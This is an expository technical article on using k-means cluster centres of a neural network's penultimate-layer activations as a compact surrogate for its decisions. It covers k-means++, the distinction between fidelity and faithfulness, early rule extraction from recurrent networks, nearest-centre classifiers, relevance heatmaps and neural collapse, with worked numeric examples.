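# Cluster centres of a neural network's last hidden layer as a compact model of its decisions

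## What is being clustered, and what would a compact model of a network be?

In a neural network that classifies images, most of the network turns the image into a list of numbers, and a final layer combines those numbers into a decision. Researchers can collect these lists for thousands of images, group similar ones and average each group to get its cluster centre. There are few enough centres for a person to look through, and they can also classify a new image by giving it the class of its nearest centre. Perhaps a few dozen points can then stand in for a network with millions of parameters. How well they do so depends on the purpose, because the centres may reproduce nearly all of the network's answers without showing what it relies on to reach them, especially for inputs unlike those used to compute the centres.

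### From a photograph to a decision

Take a photograph of a gull on a beach, and a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The photograph enters the network as a list of pixel values, x. At a common size for image networks, 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, that makes 150,528 numbers. Layer after layer transforms them, until the last hidden layer, also known as the penultimate layer, produces a much shorter list h. Everything up to and including this layer is the encoder. With f standing for the encoder,

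h = f(x).

The list h is the photograph's activation vector. A vector with 512 entries is a point in a 512-dimensional space, so we can define the distance between two photographs as the distance between their points.

What remains is simple arithmetic. For each class c the linear classifier has a list of weights w_c, as long as h, and a constant b_c. The class score is

w_c · h + b_c,

where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up". The highest score wins. Suppose h had only three entries and the gull gave h = (3, 1, 0). With weights (1, 0.5, −1) and constant 0, "waterbird" scores 3 + 0.5 + 0 = 3.5. With weights (−0.5, 1, 1) and constant 0.5, "landbird" scores −1.5 + 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 0. The network's output is "waterbird".

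People look at the penultimate layer because it is the last point before the decision. The linear classifier receives nothing of the photograph except h, so anything that affects the answer must do so through h. Two photographs with the same activation vector get the same scores, however different they look. The layer is also of moderate size. In ResNet34, a widely used image network with 34 layers, it has 512 numbers. Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, use a smaller one still, with 100 units in front of the ten outputs of a network for handwritten digits. They add a reason to expect useful groups there: early layers often capture features that several classes share, while deeper layers hold more class-specific information. (Late in training this can go as far as neural collapse, where the vectors of a class gather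 at their average.)

But not everything in h affects the decision. One entry might vary with the weather in the photograph, but if both classes give it the same weight, it does not affect the choice between them. Clustering in its usual form ignores the weights and uses only the distances between activation vectors.

### k-means and its starting points

The usual method is k-means. Given activation vectors h_1, …, h_n and a number k fixed in advance, the aim is to place k centres μ_1, …, μ_k so that the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre is as small as possible:

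φ = Σ_i min_j ‖h_i − μ_j‖².

Finding the best placement is NP-hard even for two clusters, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always succeeds. In practice people use a local search due to Stuart Lloyd, and usually it is this search that they mean by "k-means". It starts from k provisional centres and alternates two steps until nothing changes:

1. Assign each vector to its nearest centre.
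2. Move each centre to the average of the vectors in its cluster.

Neither step can raise φ. For the assignment step this is plain. For the averaging step it follows from an identity: if a set S of vectors has average m, and z is any other point, then

Σ ‖h − z‖² = Σ ‖h − m‖² + |S| · ‖m − z‖².

The average is therefore the best single centre for a group. Since there are only finitely many ways to divide the vectors, the search must end, but it may end at a poor solution. For example, with three centres and six one-dimensional activations at 0, 1, 9, 10, 100 and 101, the natural solution is one centre per pair, which gives a total squared distance of 1.5. If the centres start at 0, 100 and 101, however, all four low values go to the first centre, which moves to 5 and stays there. The total squared distance is then 82, and neither step can reduce it.

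*k-means++* (Arthur and Vassilvitskii, 2007) proposed a better way to choose the starting centres. It draws the first centre uniformly at random from the data, then draws each further centre with a probability proportional to a point's squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. Suppose the activations are 0, 1, 9 and 10, and k = 2. If the first centre is 0, the squared distances of 1, 9 and 10 are 1, 81 and 100, so their chances of being drawn next are about 0.5, 44.5 and 55 per cent. If 10 is drawn, 0 and 1 go to the centre at 0, while 9 and 10 go to the centre at 10. The centres then move to 0.5 and 9.5, and the search ends with φ = 1, the best possible value.

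For any data set whatever, Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved that

E[φ] ≤ 8(ln k + 2) · φ_OPT,

where φ_OPT is the lowest achievable cost and E denotes the average over the random draws. The factor is about 21.5 for two centres and 34.4 for ten. This is a worst case, and it already holds before the two alternating steps begin. On the four numbers above, the draws alone give an expected cost of about 2.9 times the optimum, and the alternating steps then reach the optimum from any pair of starting points.

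The proof shows that replacing a cluster's true centre with a random member doubles the cluster's sum of squared distances on average, and that choosing the member by a draw weighted by squared distance raises the sum at most eightfold on average. The logarithm in the bound accounts for the chance that the draws leave some clusters without a centre. It cannot be dropped, because on some data sets the draws do worse than the optimum by a factor that grows with ln k.

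In an earlier draft, Arthur and Vassilvitskii also compared the two methods experimentally. They scattered 10,000 points around 25 well-separated centres in 15 dimensions and ran each method 20 times with k = 25. The k-means objective averaged about 48,050 with ordinary random starts and 15.8 with k-means++. Random starts had merged true clusters, and k-means could not split them.

Later descriptions sometimes change the rule. Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, run k-means++ on the features of each class in a network that detects faults in industrial plants, but their printed algorithm weights the draws by distance rather than squared distance. On the four numbers, this would raise the chance of drawing 1 after 0 from 0.5 to 5 per cent, and the 2007 bound on the sum of squared distances, φ, no longer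 applies. Even when the rule is followed, the bound covers only φ, and a clustering of gull photographs can have a very low φ because it has sorted them by background.

### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Cluster centres, together with a rule for turning them into classes, form a surrogate model, a simpler model that stands in for the network. Calling it a "compact model of the network" could mean any of three things.

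- **Accuracy**: the surrogate is right as often as the network.
- **Fidelity**: the surrogate gives the same output as the network, including where the network is wrong. As a number, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree.
- **Faithfulness**: the surrogate reflects what causes the network's output.

A surrogate can match a network's accuracy, its outputs or its reasons, and each is a stronger requirement than the one before. Models that agree on every photograph must be equally accurate, but two models can each be right on 90 of 100 photographs and agree on only 80, because they make their mistakes on different ones. Similarly, a surrogate that reproduced the network's reasons in full would also reproduce its outputs, but a surrogate that relies on the water in the background can agree on all 100 photographs with a network that relies on the shape of the bird's bill.

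Fidelity is easy to measure by running both models on the same inputs and counting how often they agree. Agreement can be perfect on one collection of inputs and poor on another, so a fidelity score applies only to the collection it was measured on. Faithfulness is harder to test because one has to change something, for instance by putting the same gull in front of a forest, and check whether the network and the surrogate respond alike and for the same cause.

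Researchers were separating accuracy from fidelity by the mid-1990s. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and fits a decision tree to its outputs. They reported that the trees had high fidelity to the network, and listed accuracy and comprehensibility as separate merits. The gap between fidelity and faithfulness has had less attention. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, point out that anyone who interprets a simplified version of a network assumes it is a faithful proxy. One simplification they test replaces vectors inside a Transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, with the nearest k-means centre. One of their measures, "same prediction", is a measure of fidelity.

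### Where the idea came from

Clustering hidden activations is nearly as old as the modern training of neural networks. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987), Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained a network called NETtalk to turn written English into speech sounds. For each of 79 letter-sound pairs, they computed the average activation of each of the 80 hidden units, then merged the 79 resulting vectors step by step into larger groups. Vowels and consonants separated completely. Vowels grouped mainly by letter, and consonants more by similarity of sound. Three networks trained from different random starts had entirely different weights but almost the same hierarchy, which is a good argument for studying groups of activation vectors instead of single weights or units. However, Sejnowski and Rosenberg had fixed the 79 pairs beforehand, so the method could show how known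 groups were related but could not find new groups within them.

The next work was on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) trained such networks on strings from a finite-state grammar, a small diagram of nodes joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, 1989) tested a network with three hidden units on 70,000 random strings, and it accepted every grammatical string and rejected all the others. When its hidden vectors were clustered, the clusters matched the nodes of the grammar. A network with more hidden units than the task requires can pass the same tests without forming clear clusters for the nodes.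 For such a network, the grammar predicts behaviour perfectly but describes the internal states poorly, so it has high fidelity without faithfulness.

If clusters correspond to states, one can try to extract a finite state machine from the network. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes the general method: collect hidden vectors, cluster them into states, and record which state each symbol leads to, keeping the most frequent transition when there is a conflict. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a grid instead of k-means, dividing each unit's range into equal intervals. Finer and coarser grids gave different machines from the same network. Several of these could classify every training string correctly and still disagree about other strings,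 so the training data alone could not determine which machine described the network.

Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues made early use of k-means itself in *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1998). Their network had nine hidden units and learned to predict the next word category in sentences from a primary school reader. They clustered its 642 hidden vectors and built machines with 6 to 22 states. The best of these predicted 60 per cent of the categories correctly, compared with 69 per cent for the network. These accuracies don't show how often the machine and the network made the same prediction.

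Kolen, in *Fool's Gold* (1993), showed that the extracted machines can be illusory. He started a thousand hidden states within 0.01 of a common point in one recurrent network, and after fifty steps they had spread over the full range of states the network visits. Any cluster in that network, however small, would therefore group states with different futures. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found meaningful clusters in recurrent networks before any training, provided the initial weights were small, so finding clusters does not prove that the network learned them. Still, *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) tested the basic assumption that hidden states with similar meaning cluster together and found support for it in most of the cases examined.

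Kolen exempted feed-forward networks, the kind that classifies the gull, from his criticism, arguing that each layer is a continuous and reversible map and therefore keeps neighbouring points together. An encoder that reduces 150,528 numbers to 512 cannot be both continuous and reversible. The penultimate layer needs only a weaker property, because h is not fed back into the network and only the linear classifier follows it. Moving h by a distance d changes the score of class c by at most d times the length of w_c, so an activation vector very close to its centre gets nearly the same scores as the centre.

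## How are the centres computed and turned into a classifier?

The starting point is a network that has finished training. Its weights stay fixed, and the only new quantities are the centres and a rule that turns them into classes. The steps are:

1. Run the training images through the encoder and record each activation vector, together with the image's label and the network's output.
2. If necessary, rescale the vectors or reduce their number of entries.
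3. Group the vectors with k-means.
4. Give each centre a class, or a frequency for every class.
5. For a new image, compute the activation vector with the same encoder, treat it as in step 2, and read the class off the nearest centre or centres.

### Pooled and class-wise clustering

Pooled clustering runs k-means on all the vectors together, without their labels. The labels are then used to find the majority class in each cluster, and a new image gets the majority class of the cluster it falls into. Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, also cluster first and use the labels afterwards. They apply Deep Embedded Clustering, a relative of k-means that first compresses the activations with a small network of its own, to several layers. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does It Look There?*, use k-means itself on vectors for image patches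 instead of whole images, with 32 centres shared by all ten classes of handwritten digits.

The alternative is to cluster each class's vectors separately, so that every centre belongs to a class from the start. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) does this by running k-means on the training vectors of each class. Its method, KMEx (K-Means Explainer), then replaces the linear classifier with a nearest-centre rule that uses Euclidean distance.

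A made-up network whose activation vectors have only two entries shows how the two routes can differ. Its waterbird score is the first entry and its landbird score is always 3, so it outputs "waterbird" whenever the first entry is above 3. The second entry has no effect. There are seven training vectors, and the network gets all of them right:

- waterbirds: (4, 0), (4, 2), (8, 8), (8, 10)
- landbirds: (1, 1), (1, 8), (1, 10)

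With k = 3, the best pooled clustering groups the landbird at (1, 1) with the waterbirds at (4, 0) and (4, 2). Class-wise clustering with two centres per class keeps the landbird separate from the waterbirds. The table gives the squared distance from each centre to two new inputs, and squaring does not change which centre is nearest.

| Route | Centre | Training vectors in the cluster | Squared distance to (2, 2) | Squared distance to (4, 9) |
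|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | (3, 1) | 2 waterbirds, 1 landbird | 2 | 65 |
| Pooled | (1, 9) | 2 landbirds | 50 | 9 |
| Pooled | (8, 9) | 2 waterbirds | 85 | 16 |
| Class-wise | (4, 1) | 2 waterbirds | 5 | 64 |
| Class-wise | (8, 9) | 2 waterbirds | 85 | 16 |
| Class-wise | (1, 1) | 1 landbird | 2 | 73 |
| Class-wise | (1, 9) | 2 landbirds | 50 | 9 |

The network classifies (2, 2) as a landbird because the first entry is below 3. The nearest pooled centre is (3, 1), where waterbirds have the majority, so the pooled surrogate disagrees with the network. The nearest class-wise centre is (1, 1), a landbird centre, so the class-wise surrogate agrees. The network classifies (4, 9) as a waterbird, but both surrogates classify it as a landbird because the nearest centre in each is the landbird centre (1, 9). The nearest-centre rule puts the boundary halfway between (1, 9) and (8, 9), at a first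 entry of 4.5, while the network's boundary is at 3. Class-wise clustering prevents classes from mixing within a cluster, but it does not make the surrogate's boundaries match the network's.

A training image that the network misclassifies can be assigned either to its labelled class or to the class the network predicts. Gautam and colleagues and Liu and Arık use the labels. For a surrogate that should reproduce the network, including its mistakes, the network's predictions are the more natural choice. Otherwise, a landbird that the network mistakes for a waterbird would pull a landbird centre towards the waterbirds. Often the choice hardly matters, because large networks fit their training data so well. In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026), a ResNet34 reaches 100 per cent training accuracy on handwritten digits and on 200 bird species, but 95.6 per cent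 on STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A third option, from *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021), is to sort the vectors by the network's output and then cluster the correct and mistaken ones separately. That paper uses the clusters to raise an alarm when a new vector resembles past mistakes, but the same sorting would work for centres.

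### The soft version

A majority vote throws information away, since the centre at (3, 1) counts as purely waterbird although a third of its cluster are landbirds. Liu and Arık keep the class frequencies and weight them by how strongly the input x belongs to each cluster k:

p(y|x) = Σ_k p(y|k) · p(k|x).

Here p(y|k) is the share of class y among the training vectors in cluster k, and p(k|x) is the membership of x in that cluster. The memberships add up to 1. A common formula for them, which Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, use, is

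p(k|x) = exp(−β‖h − μ_k‖²) / Σ_j exp(−β‖h − μ_j‖²).

The number β controls how sharply membership falls with distance. As β grows, the nearest centre's share of the membership approaches 1, and the soft rule approaches the hard one.

With β = 0.1, the input (2, 2) has a membership of 0.992 in the mixed cluster, 0.008 in the landbird cluster and 0.0002 in the waterbird cluster. Its waterbird probability is 0.992 × 2/3 + 0.0002, or about 0.66. The answer is still wrong, but the probability is low enough to suggest some doubt. With class-wise centres, each p(y|k) is either 0 or 1, so the probability of a class is the total membership of its centres. This gives landbird, the network's answer, a probability of 0.58.

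These probabilities depend heavily on the membership formula and don't estimate the network's confidence. In *ProtoTEx* (2022), which explains text classifiers by prototypes, membership is inversely proportional to distance, so a centre twice as far away gets half the weight. Under that rule, the distant waterbird centre (8, 9) would have 11 per cent of the membership of (2, 2), up from 0.02 per cent. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Kauffmann and colleagues set β so that the largest membership would average 0.9, or 0.8 for plain k-means. Boubekki and Clemmensen also use exponentials but pick the class of the most similar centre, so their predictions are the same as those of the original KMEx.

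### How much the centres replace

In a ResNet34 whose activation vectors have 512 entries, five centres for each of ten classes take up 10 × 5 × 512 = 25,600 numbers, plus 50 class labels. Storing the activation vectors of all 60,000 training images in the MNIST handwritten-digit set would take about 30.7 million numbers, 1,200 times as many.

The surrogate is slightly larger than the original network. It still uses the whole encoder, which in a ResNet34 has about 21.3 million weights, to compute the h that is compared with the centres. The centres replace only the linear classifier, which is smaller than they are. With ten classes, the classifier has 10 × 512 weights and 10 constants, or 5,130 numbers. For 200 bird species with ten centres each, the centres take 1,024,000 numbers and the linear classifier 102,600.

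"Compact" here means that there are few centres to inspect. They summarise only the final decision step, and the computation of h from pixels stays as opaque as before. Gautam and colleagues describe the result of KMEx as another model, which reuses the encoder but computes its predictions differently.

The linear classifier already has one weight vector per class, and Boubekki and Clemmensen show that these vectors can mathematically serve as prototypes. However, they lie far from the data. A weight vector indicates which side of the space a class lies on, rather than a place where the class's images are, as a centre does. In the paper's experiments on three datasets, the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) between a class's weight vector and its activation vectors was about 0.5, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 for a single k-means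 centre.

Clustering neurons can also shrink the network itself. *DeepAbstract* (2020) describes each neuron by its activations over many inputs, runs k-means on these descriptions and merges similar neurons. The smaller network is easier to verify but contains no typical cases to inspect.

### Choices that change the result

k-means treats all entries of h alike, so an entry with a wider range has more influence on the clusters. Suppose the first entry in the bird example were three times as large and its weight in the waterbird score a third as large. The network would give the same scores for every input, but the best pooled clustering with k = 3 would now have two groups of waterbirds and one group of all three landbirds, and the new input, now at (6, 2), would be classified correctly. In networks that set negative activations to zero, as most image networks do, one can rescale any hidden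 unit this way without changing the outputs, so the clusters depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

The length of the vectors also matters. Kauffmann and colleagues rescaled every vector to length 1 before clustering activations from several layers of VGG-16, an older image network. The vectors were so dispersed that k-means would otherwise have produced singular clusters. Liu and Arık also gave all vectors the same length so that they could compare layers.

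Rescaling vectors to length 1 brings k-means close to clustering by cosine similarity, because the Euclidean distance between unit vectors depends only on the angle between them. The match is exact only if one rescales the centres too, since an average of unit vectors is shorter than 1. Switching from Euclidean distance to cosine similarity can drastically change which centres are closest. By Euclidean distance, (8, 9) is the class-wise centre farthest from (2, 2), but by cosine similarity it is the second closest, at 0.998.

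Whether the similarity measure should take the length of h into account depends on the linear classifier. If all the classifier's constants are zero, doubling h doubles every score and leaves the highest-scoring class unchanged, so the measure can ignore length. With nonzero constants, length can change the class. The example network classifies (2, 2) as a landbird but (4, 4), which has the same direction, as a waterbird. Gautam and colleagues compared seven similarity measures for KMEx. Most of the distance-based measures gave similar accuracy, and Euclidean distance did best over all their criteria.

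Li, Yin and colleagues apply principal component analysis before k-means. It keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most and drops the rest, which makes clustering faster and removes some noise. However, the directions that vary most may not be the ones that matter to the network's decisions. In the bird example, the direction of greatest variation lies mostly along the second entry, which the network ignores.

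K-means can stop at a poor solution, so people usually run it from several random starts and keep the run with the lowest total squared distance φ. A lower φ doesn't necessarily improve the surrogate's fidelity. The choice of algorithm can matter much more. When Gautam and colleagues tried bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits the data in two, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, dropped from 85.3 to 51.1 per cent.

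**Subsampling.** Each round of k-means compares every vector with every centre, so the computation grows with the number of vectors, their length and the number of centres. Gautam and colleagues suggest clustering a subset when the data are very large, and Li, Yin and colleagues use a random tenth of the training images. Boubekki and Clemmensen call scalability the main limitation of their approach, though in their preliminary results performance held up on subsets. Subsampling is likely to miss small subgroups. If a class contains 20 images of an unusual kind, a random tenth will include two of them on average, with a 12 per cent chance of including none.

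### How many centres?

Most of this work sets k, the number of centres, by hand. Gautam and colleagues use 5 centres per class on most datasets and 20 on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that their network sorts into male and female. They list having to choose this number beforehand as a limitation. Li, Yin and colleagues chose 32 "to balance diversity and simplicity".

The best-known rule is the elbow criterion: plot φ against k and look for the point where the curve bends and further centres bring little. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, argues that people should give it up. The optimal φ falls with every added centre until it reaches zero, whether or not the data contain clusters, and the curve looks much the same for evenly spread points as for three separate groups. Where the bend appears depends on the scale of the axes and the range of k on the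 plot. The bird example has a bend of this kind:

| k (pooled) | Lowest φ | Training vectors on which surrogate and network agree | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174.6 | 4 of 7 | – |
| 2 | 61 | 4 of 7 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 of 7 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 of 7 | 28.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 of 7 | 21.3 |

The eye picks k = 3, where the surrogate still misclassifies the landbird at (1, 1). The last column is one of the alternatives that Schubert recommends, the variance ratio criterion from the 1970s. For n vectors it is

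[(φ_1 − φ_k) / (k − 1)] / [φ_k / (n − k)],

where φ_k is the cost with k centres. It compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them and charges for each extra centre. Here it narrowly prefers k = 4.

In Schubert's test with 25 partly overlapping groups, every elbow formula failed, while the variance ratio gave the correct number. The silhouette, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, gave 21 because it merged groups that touched. On evenly spread data with no clusters, the variance ratio gave 9 or 20 depending on the range of k, although its poor values were a sign that neither number was meaningful. A corrected version of the Bayesian information criterion, which balances the fit against the number of centres, gave 25 for the grouped data and a single cluster for the even data.

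*Outside the Box* (2019) uses a related rule when it clusters each class's vectors to detect unfamiliar inputs. It adds clusters until the relative improvement in φ drops below a threshold. The relative improvement does not depend on units, but a small first gain can stop the search too early. In the bird example, the second centre removes 65 per cent of φ and the third removes 80 per cent of what is left, so a threshold of 70 per cent would stop the search before the third.

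None of these criteria involves the network's decisions. If the purpose is to imitate the network, it makes more sense to raise k until fidelity levels off, which happens at k = 4 in the table. *DeepAbstract* applies a similar rule to neurons, merging them only as far as accuracy stays above a set limit. Fidelity must be measured on images that were not used in the clustering, because with enough centres every training vector can have its own. Average fidelity is also a poor measure of how well the model handles rare cases, because a subgroup that makes up 1 per cent of the images can change it by at most one percentage point.

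A bigger problem is that one centre per class can be enough to reproduce the outputs if the classes lie far apart. Fidelity then levels off at once, and the rule gives no reason to add more centres. When Gautam and colleagues varied the number of centres per class, nearly all their scores stayed flat, but the portraits nearest to the centres became more varied for a while before this variety levelled off too. They measured variety by attributes such as those in CelebA's annotations. Enough centres to reproduce the outputs can therefore be too few to show what kinds of image a class contains.

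### Making a centre visible

A centre is a list of 512 averages, and usually no photograph has exactly that activation vector. The standard solution is to show the training images whose vectors are nearest to the centre. Gautam and colleagues justify this by arguing that k-means places centres where the data are, so a centre is unlikely to be far from all real images.

This is reasonable for tight clusters but can mislead for mixed ones. For example, the two training vectors nearest the pooled centre (3, 1) are the waterbirds at (4, 0) and (4, 2), so showing only those two images would suggest a pure waterbird cluster and hide the landbird. The network, however, scores the centre itself 3 for both classes, which is a tie.

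Even a good display leaves open what the images have in common that made k-means group them. Two gulls over the sea might share a bill shape or a grey background. To find out, Kauffmann and colleagues rewrite the cluster assignment as a small neural network, which makes it possible to trace an assignment back to the pixels. The rewriting rests on a subtraction. An input belongs to cluster c if its squared distance to μ_c is smaller than to any other centre μ_k, and in the difference between the two squared distances the term ‖h‖² cancels:

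z_k = ‖h − μ_k‖² − ‖h − μ_c‖² = 2(μ_c − μ_k) · h + ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖².

This is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, just like a unit in an ordinary linear layer. A second layer takes the minimum over the competing centres,

g_c = min over k ≠ c of z_k,

and the input belongs to cluster c exactly when g_c is positive. The weights follow directly from the centres, so there is nothing to train. Placed on top of the encoder, the two layers form one network from pixels to clusters.

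For the input (2, 2) and the class-wise centre (1, 1), the competitor (4, 1) gives z = −6 × 2 + 0 × 2 + 15 = 3. This is the input's squared distance to the competitor, 5, minus its squared distance to the centre, 2. The other two competitors give 48 and 83, so g_c = 3.

The next step is to divide g_c among the entries of h. Kauffmann and colleagues first share it out among the competitors in proportion to exp(−βz_k), so that the closest ones get the most. If m is the midpoint between μ_c and a competitor, entry i then gets a part in proportion to

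(h_i − m_i) · 2(μ_c − μ_k)_i.

For a single competitor, these parts add up exactly to z_k. In the example, the midpoint is (2.5, 1), so the first entry gets (2 − 2.5) × (−6) = 3 and the second gets 0. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a standard technique, then passes these parts back through the encoder until every pixel has a share, which produces a heatmap of the image.

This explains why an image belongs to one cluster instead of another, which may not explain why it belongs to its class. For example, the input (1, 6) has (1, 9) as its nearest class-wise centre, and the closest competitor is (1, 1), another landbird centre. That comparison assigns all the relevance to the second entry, which distinguishes two kinds of landbird. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) offers a version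 that fits the class decision better. It rewrites two-class nearest-neighbour classifiers as networks in which every first-layer unit compares points of opposite classes. Applied to the centres, this method compares (1, 9) with the nearest waterbird centre, (4, 1).

The difference in squared distance is then 25. The midpoint formula attributes 9 of this to the first entry and 16 to the second, although the second entry has no effect on the network's output. This split correctly describes the nearest-centre rule, because that rule measures distance in every direction.

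## Why can a few centres reproduce a trained network's decisions?

The nearest-centre rule compares distances, but comparing squared distances reduces to comparing weighted sums, which is what the network's last layer does. The heatmap method of Kauffmann and colleagues uses the same reduction. The surrogate and the network can then agree either because their boundaries coincide or because the boundaries differ only where hardly any activation vectors lie.

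### The nearest centre as a linear rule

Expanding the squared distance from an activation vector h to a centre μ_k gives

‖h − μ_k‖² = ‖h‖² − 2μ_k · h + ‖μ_k‖².

The term ‖h‖² again drops out of the comparison. If we divide the rest by −2, the nearest centre is the one with the highest value of

μ_k · h − ½‖μ_k‖².

A centre's score has the same form as the network's class score, w_c · h + b_c, with the centre as the weights and minus half its squared length as the constant. A surrogate with one centre per class is therefore a linear classifier whose weights come from averaging. In the bird example, the input (2, 2) scores 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 for the landbird centre (1, 1) and 8 + 2 − 8.5 = 1.5 for the waterbird centre (4, 1), so the surrogate classifies it as a landbird.

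With several centres per class, a class's score is the highest score among its centres, which makes the rule piecewise linear. In the bird example, the four class-wise centres are (4, 1) and (8, 9) for waterbirds and (1, 1) and (1, 9) for landbirds. The surrogate's boundary runs straight up at a first entry of 2.5 until the second entry reaches 5, slants across to (4.5, 5.75), and then runs up again. The network's boundary is a straight line at a first entry of 3. The two rules disagree only in the gaps between these boundaries. None of the seven training vectors lies in a gap, but the new input (4, 9) does.

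A surrogate with many centres can form more complicated class regions than the network's last layer, which is a linear classifier. If a linear classifier assigns two vectors to the same class, it also assigns every point on the line between them to that class, along with the average of any group of vectors in the class. So when class-wise clustering uses the network's own predictions, the network always assigns each centre to the same class as its members.

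### Neural collapse

The boundaries coincide when training has arranged the activation vectors and the weights in a particular way. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* that networks tend towards this arrangement if training continues after they classify nearly every training image correctly. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, can still fall at that stage because it also gets smaller as the differences between the class scores grow.

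Let μ_c be the average activation vector of class c over the training images, μ_G the average of all the class averages, and C the number of classes. Neural collapse has four parts:

1. **Variability collapse.** The vectors of a class gather at their average. In symbols, the within-class covariance Σ_W, which is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images, tends to zero.
2. **Even spacing.** The distances ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ become equal for all classes, and the cosine of the angle between any two of the vectors μ_c − μ_G tends to −1/(C − 1). This is the widest angle that all pairs can share: 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 for ten.
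3. **Alignment.** The weights come to point the same way as the class averages, w_c → α(μ_c − μ_G), with the same positive number α for every class.
4. **Nearest-average decisions.** The class with the highest score w_c · h + b_c becomes the class with the smallest distance ‖h − μ_c‖.

Papyan and colleagues also offer a reason for the even spacing. They assumed that the class averages have limited length and that the vectors scatter around them at random. They then proved that, as the scatter shrinks, the chance of a wrong classification falls fastest when the averages are evenly spaced.

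### From alignment to equal decisions

Adding the same vector to the weights of every class raises all the scores equally and changes no decision. The same is true of adding one number to all the constants. The network therefore makes the same decisions as the nearest-average rule whenever

w_c = αμ_c + v and b_c = −(α/2)‖μ_c‖² + β,

where α is positive and all classes share α, v and β. The score of class c is then

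α(μ_c · h − ½‖μ_c‖²) + v · h + β.

The last two terms are the same for every class, and what remains is the nearest-average score multiplied by α.

Alignment satisfies the condition on the weights, with v = −αμ_G. The constants b_c must also make b_c + (α/2)‖μ_c‖² the same for all classes. If the constants are all equal, the class averages must be equally far from the origin. Even spacing does not guarantee this, because it only makes them equally far from μ_G.

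For a one-dimensional example, suppose the averages of classes A and B are 2 and 6, so μ_G = 4, and take α = 1. The aligned weights are −2 and 2. With equal constants, the boundary is at h = 0, and the network wrongly puts even the average of class A into class B. The condition requires the constant of A to exceed that of B by ½(36 − 4) = 16, which moves the boundary to h = 4, halfway between the averages.

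Papyan and colleagues prove that the right constants arise when the last layer minimises squared error on collapsed, evenly spaced vectors. The constants are then

b_c = 1/C − α(μ_c − μ_G) · μ_G,

and these satisfy the condition because all the averages are equally far from μ_G. For cross-entropy, the loss that image classifiers usually minimise, they prove a similar result for a classifier without constants, with the class averages measured from μ_G.

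When the weights and constants meet these conditions, the two rules agree for every h, however far it is from the averages. Variability collapse helps produce the alignment in the proofs, but the vectors of new images do not have to collapse for the rules to agree on them.

### How often do the rules disagree?

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, STL-10, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They tried 10 learning rates for each network on ImageNet and 25 on the other datasets. Training lasted 300 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet and 350 on the others. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they kept the network with the lowest test error at the end of training.

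For these networks they recorded how often the output on a test image differed from the class with the nearest training average. This rate fell towards zero as training progressed. It equals one minus the fidelity of a surrogate with a single centre per class. In *Neural Collapse*, a review of the field, Kothapalli (2022) uses the same rate, computed on training images, to measure the fourth part of collapse. The final ImageNet networks classified only 50 to 64 per cent of test images correctly, so a surrogate that matches their decisions must also repeat many of their mistakes.

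The conditions favoured collapse, because every class had the same number of training images and there was no data augmentation, the common practice of randomly altering images during training. In *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022) used datasets without balancing them and measured the disagreement at several layers of ResNets. The disagreement was lower in deeper layers, which supports clustering the penultimate layer. They found a similar simplification in BERT, a language model, trained on text tasks with two classes.

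### Clusters inside one decision region

Even without neural collapse, a network's decisions can still match those made from its cluster centres if the clusters are small compared with their distance from the network's decision boundaries.

Take a centre μ that the network assigns to class c. For any other class j, the score margin at the centre is

m_j = (w_c − w_j) · μ + b_c − b_j.

If we move from the centre to h = μ + δ, the margin becomes m_j + (w_c − w_j) · δ. The product of two vectors cannot be more negative than minus the product of their lengths, so the new margin is at least

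m_j − ‖w_c − w_j‖ ‖δ‖.

This is positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than m_j / ‖w_c − w_j‖, which is the distance from the centre to the boundary between c and j. The distance to the nearest boundary is therefore

r = min over j ≠ c of m_j / ‖w_c − w_j‖.

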